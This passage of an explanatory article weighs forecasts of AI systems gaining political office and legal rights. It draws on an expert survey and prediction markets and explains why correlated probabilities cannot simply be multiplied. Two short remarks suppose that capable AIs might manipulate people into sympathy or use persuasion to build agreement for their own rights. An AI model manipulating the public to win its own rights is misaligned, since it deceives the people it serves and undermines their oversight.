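The experts' median estimate was an 80% chance that at least 10,000 digital minds would consistently ask for legal protection, and a 70% chance that at least that many would consistently ask for civil rights. But the experts disagreed about the political effect. Their median estimate was a 37.5% chance that the rights of digital minds would become one of the five most contentious issues in US politics, and the middle half of the answers spanned almost 59 percentage points. Some thought capable AIs would draw attention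 to themselves or manipulate people into sympathy. Others expected companies to train AI not to ask for rights, or expected wars and job losses to draw attention away from the subject.

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who think digital minds are likely or important. That would tend to make the dates too early, but its effect on the forecasts of public opinion is less clear.

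### Why the chances cannot simply be multiplied

Manifold puts the chance of an elected AI at 28% and the chance of federal property rights for AI at 38%. The chance of both is not necessarily the product of these figures, 11%, because the two events may share a cause. Calculating it would require the chance of property rights given that an AI has won office, but the market estimates the chance of property rights whether or not that happens.

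Suppose there is a 50% chance that the public comes to trust AI with political decisions. If it does, a stand-in has a 50% chance of winning office, and AI has a 50% chance of gaining property rights. If it doesn't, each chance is only 10%. The chance of both events is then (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5) + (0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1) = 0.13, or 13%. Each event has a 30% chance on average, and multiplying those averages gives only 9%. With four such events, the error is proportionally much larger, because multiplying gives 0.8% when the true figure is 3.1%.

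A link between the steps can also lower the combined chance, if success in one makes the other less likely. For example, if a stand-in's victory alarmed people, the chance of property rights might be 10% after a victory and 39% without one.

| How the two events are related | Chance of each | Chance of both |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 30% | 9% |
| Both depend on public trust | 30% | 13% |
| Victory causes a backlash | 30% | 3% |

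An AI could win office and AI could gain rights by 2040 without the first causing the second. A victory in November 2039, for example, would probably come too late to have caused the change in the law. The two events may also happen in different countries. A Brazilian councillor who obeys an AI would satisfy the 28% market but could not vote on American property law.

A better estimate would combine the chance that a stand-in wins in a particular country with the chance that the country would then grant rights. Caviola and Saad's survey comes closest to this method because its questions cover what would follow if digital minds existed, but they don't assume an election win. No prediction market has covered whether winning office would lead to rights.

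### Why faster AI need not mean faster constitutional change

If AI improved twice as fast, that would not halve all these waiting times. Changing the US Constitution is slow mostly because people have to agree, and 38 states would still have to approve an amendment even if an AI drafted it in seconds.

States can ratify a constitutional amendment quickly when few people object. In 1971 they took about 100 days to ratify the one that lowered the voting age to 18. The Equal Rights Amendment, which would have guaranteed equal rights regardless of sex, passed Congress in 1972 and was still three states short when its deadline expired in 1982. Faster AI progress would speed up an amendment only if it brought people closer to agreement.

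More capable AI could also delay legal rights by leading politicians to write stricter bans. According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, politicians in several states want definitive answers about whether AI could soon be conscious, but experts are divided and seem unlikely to settle the matter soon. The experts in Caviola and Saad's survey thought people might be more willing to share resources with AI if it made them richer, but might also resist giving rights to systems whose work they relied on or whose power they feared.

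A very persuasive AI could try to create the agreement itself. It would need to succeed in far more places than an ordinary election requires, because a narrow national majority is not enough.

The age requirement doesn't respond to progress at all, because a brilliant AI takes as long to turn 35 as a mediocre one.

Ordinary laws can change much faster. If companies wanted their AI agents to sign contracts and hold money, a legislature could allow it by a simple majority in one session. A human stand-in for an AI needs no new law in most places. Faster AI progress is therefore a good reason to expect stronger AI persuasion, more serious stand-in campaigns and perhaps some private-law rights sooner, but not an AI president.
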